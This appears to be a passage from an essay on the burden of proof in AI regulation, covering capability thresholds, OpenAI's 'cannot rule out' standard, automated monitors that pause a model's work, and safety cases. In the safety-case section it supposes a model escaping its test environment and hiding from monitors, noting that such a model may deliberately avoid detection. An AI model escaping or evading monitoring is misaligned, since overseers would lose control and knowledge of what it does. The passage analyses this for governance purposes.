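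There are good reasons to expect more of developers than of their critics. Like taxpayers, developers already hold most of the evidence. They also profit from their systems, while other people would bear much of the harm.

The main objection is that doing without a technology carries risks too. If a regulator delays a good medicine for a year, patients whom the medicine would have saved die, though nobody can identify them. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of encryption, which the U.S. government once tried to restrict because it could help criminals hide their messages. Officials limited exports and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations ended most of these restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible. If the government had required proof that no criminal would benefit from encryption,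 it would have banned encryption permanently.

The strong version also has trouble with laws that might themselves be dangerous. Suppose a ban on advanced AI could leave hospitals defenceless against foreign hackers. Under the strong version, the ban's supporters may not impose it because they can't prove this won't happen, and developers may not build the AI because they can't prove it is safe. To decide between them, the government has to compare the two dangers, which again means weighing how likely and how harmful each one is.

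The risks of delay can also be used to argue for or against restrictions. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under deep uncertainty, notes that uncertainty tempts governments to postpone action but that "delay carries its own risks". The warning was meant for governments that hesitate to regulate, but a developer could use it just as well against a government that hesitates to approve a medical AI.

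Kapoor and Narayanan accept some precaution. They think a law needs stronger justification if it addresses harms that nobody has yet observed, if it burdens companies for what other people might do with their products, or if officials impose it by decree, and that each condition that applies adds to the justification needed. A ban on releasing models that criminals might misuse meets the first two conditions, and would meet all three if a president ordered it alone. If a legislature required companies to report their own accidents, none of the conditions would apply.

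### "Cannot rule out"

AI companies already apply a form of precaution to themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model called Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the level it calls Critical. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

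OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do these things, but the doubt was enough for the company to pause internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also told Axios that it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further tests had convinced the company that Astra met the threshold. Two days later, OpenAI released the model with stronger protections. Under these rules, the company must add safeguards to a model with a dangerous capability but may still sell it.

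When OpenAI applies its "cannot rule out" standard, it asks whether test results and expert opinion leave a serious doubt. It evidently doesn't require complete certainty, which would be impossible, because it assessed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as below the Critical level. Under the error-cost formula, a doubt might be enough to justify extra security. If that security costs a hundredth as much as the harm it would prevent, the company should pay for it whenever the probability of the dangerous capability is above about 1%.

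OpenAI uses a similar default on a much smaller scale. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated monitors alert staff when a model may have crossed an important security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the model's work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An unnecessary pause wastes some computing time, but a missed intrusion might let the model attack another company, so it makes sense to require proof that the alarm is false.

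A capability threshold concerns a much narrower question than p(doom) does. Testers can check whether a model breaks into a well-defended computer system, then repeat the test and have other people check the result. Such evidence can arrive quickly, as it did in the 25 days between OpenAI's doubt and its conclusion. Hubinger could not use an experiment of that kind to find out whether his 10% should be 1%.

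Showing that a model has a dangerous capability doesn't establish how likely a disaster is. Astra might be able to attack a power grid, but perhaps nobody will ever ask it to, or the safeguards will stop everyone who tries. Whoever sets the threshold still has to judge which abilities could plausibly lead to severe harm, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That judgement is a rough forecast, but it is easier to defend than a p(doom) because stolen passwords and disabled hospitals are familiar harms. A threshold for "able to exterminate humanity" would bring back most of the disagreements over p(doom).

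### Safety cases

Once a model has a dangerous capability, its developer can no longer argue that it is too weak to do harm, and must argue that it is safe for other reasons. Engineers in some hazardous industries set out such an argument in a document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured and defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models should also be able to explain why their systems are safe enough. This requirement has little force unless someone other than the developer decides what counts as safe enough.

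In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further than most earlier company policies by applying the idea of safety cases to training as well as release. It said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each more capable generation of models behaves in new and complex ways. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development. The company was also holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

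A safety case can include numerical probabilities. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes a method in which developers divide the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims, and may assign each a probability and combine the results. In the same year, Anthropic wrote that a safety case should ideally support "a bound on the probability of catastrophe". Suppose a developer shows that a model escapes from its test environment at most once in 100 attempts, and that monitors miss at most one escape in 100. If the two failures are independent, at most one attempt in 10,000 succeeds unnoticed. But a model that is clever enough to escape may also be unusually good at hiding, in which case the figure could be closer to one in 100. Pumps in nuclear reactors also raised the problem of dependent failures, although a model, unlike a pump, may try to avoid detection.

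A developer's low estimate can be as hard to support as a critic's high one. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to estimates such as 10% apply equally to a company's claim that the chance of catastrophe is below one in 10,000. Under their asymmetry, critics bear the burden of proof, so the company doesn't have to give an estimate at all. If a government demands a safety case, the company must produce one, and the same lack of evidence counts against it.

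The standard of proof then matters more than who bears the burden. If a government accepted any safety case that sounded sensible, developers would bear the burden in name only. If it demanded proof that the risk was below one in a million, no developer could comply. The requirement would amount to a ban, and its supporters would have to justify it as one. In *Addington*, the Supreme Court avoided an unattainable standard so that people who needed treatment could get it. A government that thinks AI could cure diseases has a similar reason to choose a standard that a careful developer could meet.

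OpenAI made one exception to this approach in September 2026. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, it said that nobody should let AI systems improve themselves without human involvement "unless and until it can be done safely". This position is close to the strong precautionary principle, but it covers only one activity, which OpenAI says is not yet happening. OpenAI also asked for international standards defining what counts as good evidence.

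Without such standards, each company decides for itself whether its evidence is good enough. OpenAI's safety reviews may go to an internal advisory group, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Even conscientious reviewers there belong to the organisation whose product they might have to delay. A government that relied on their conclusions would need its own experts to examine the safety cases, just as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission needed an outside panel to find out how uncertain its reactor figures were.
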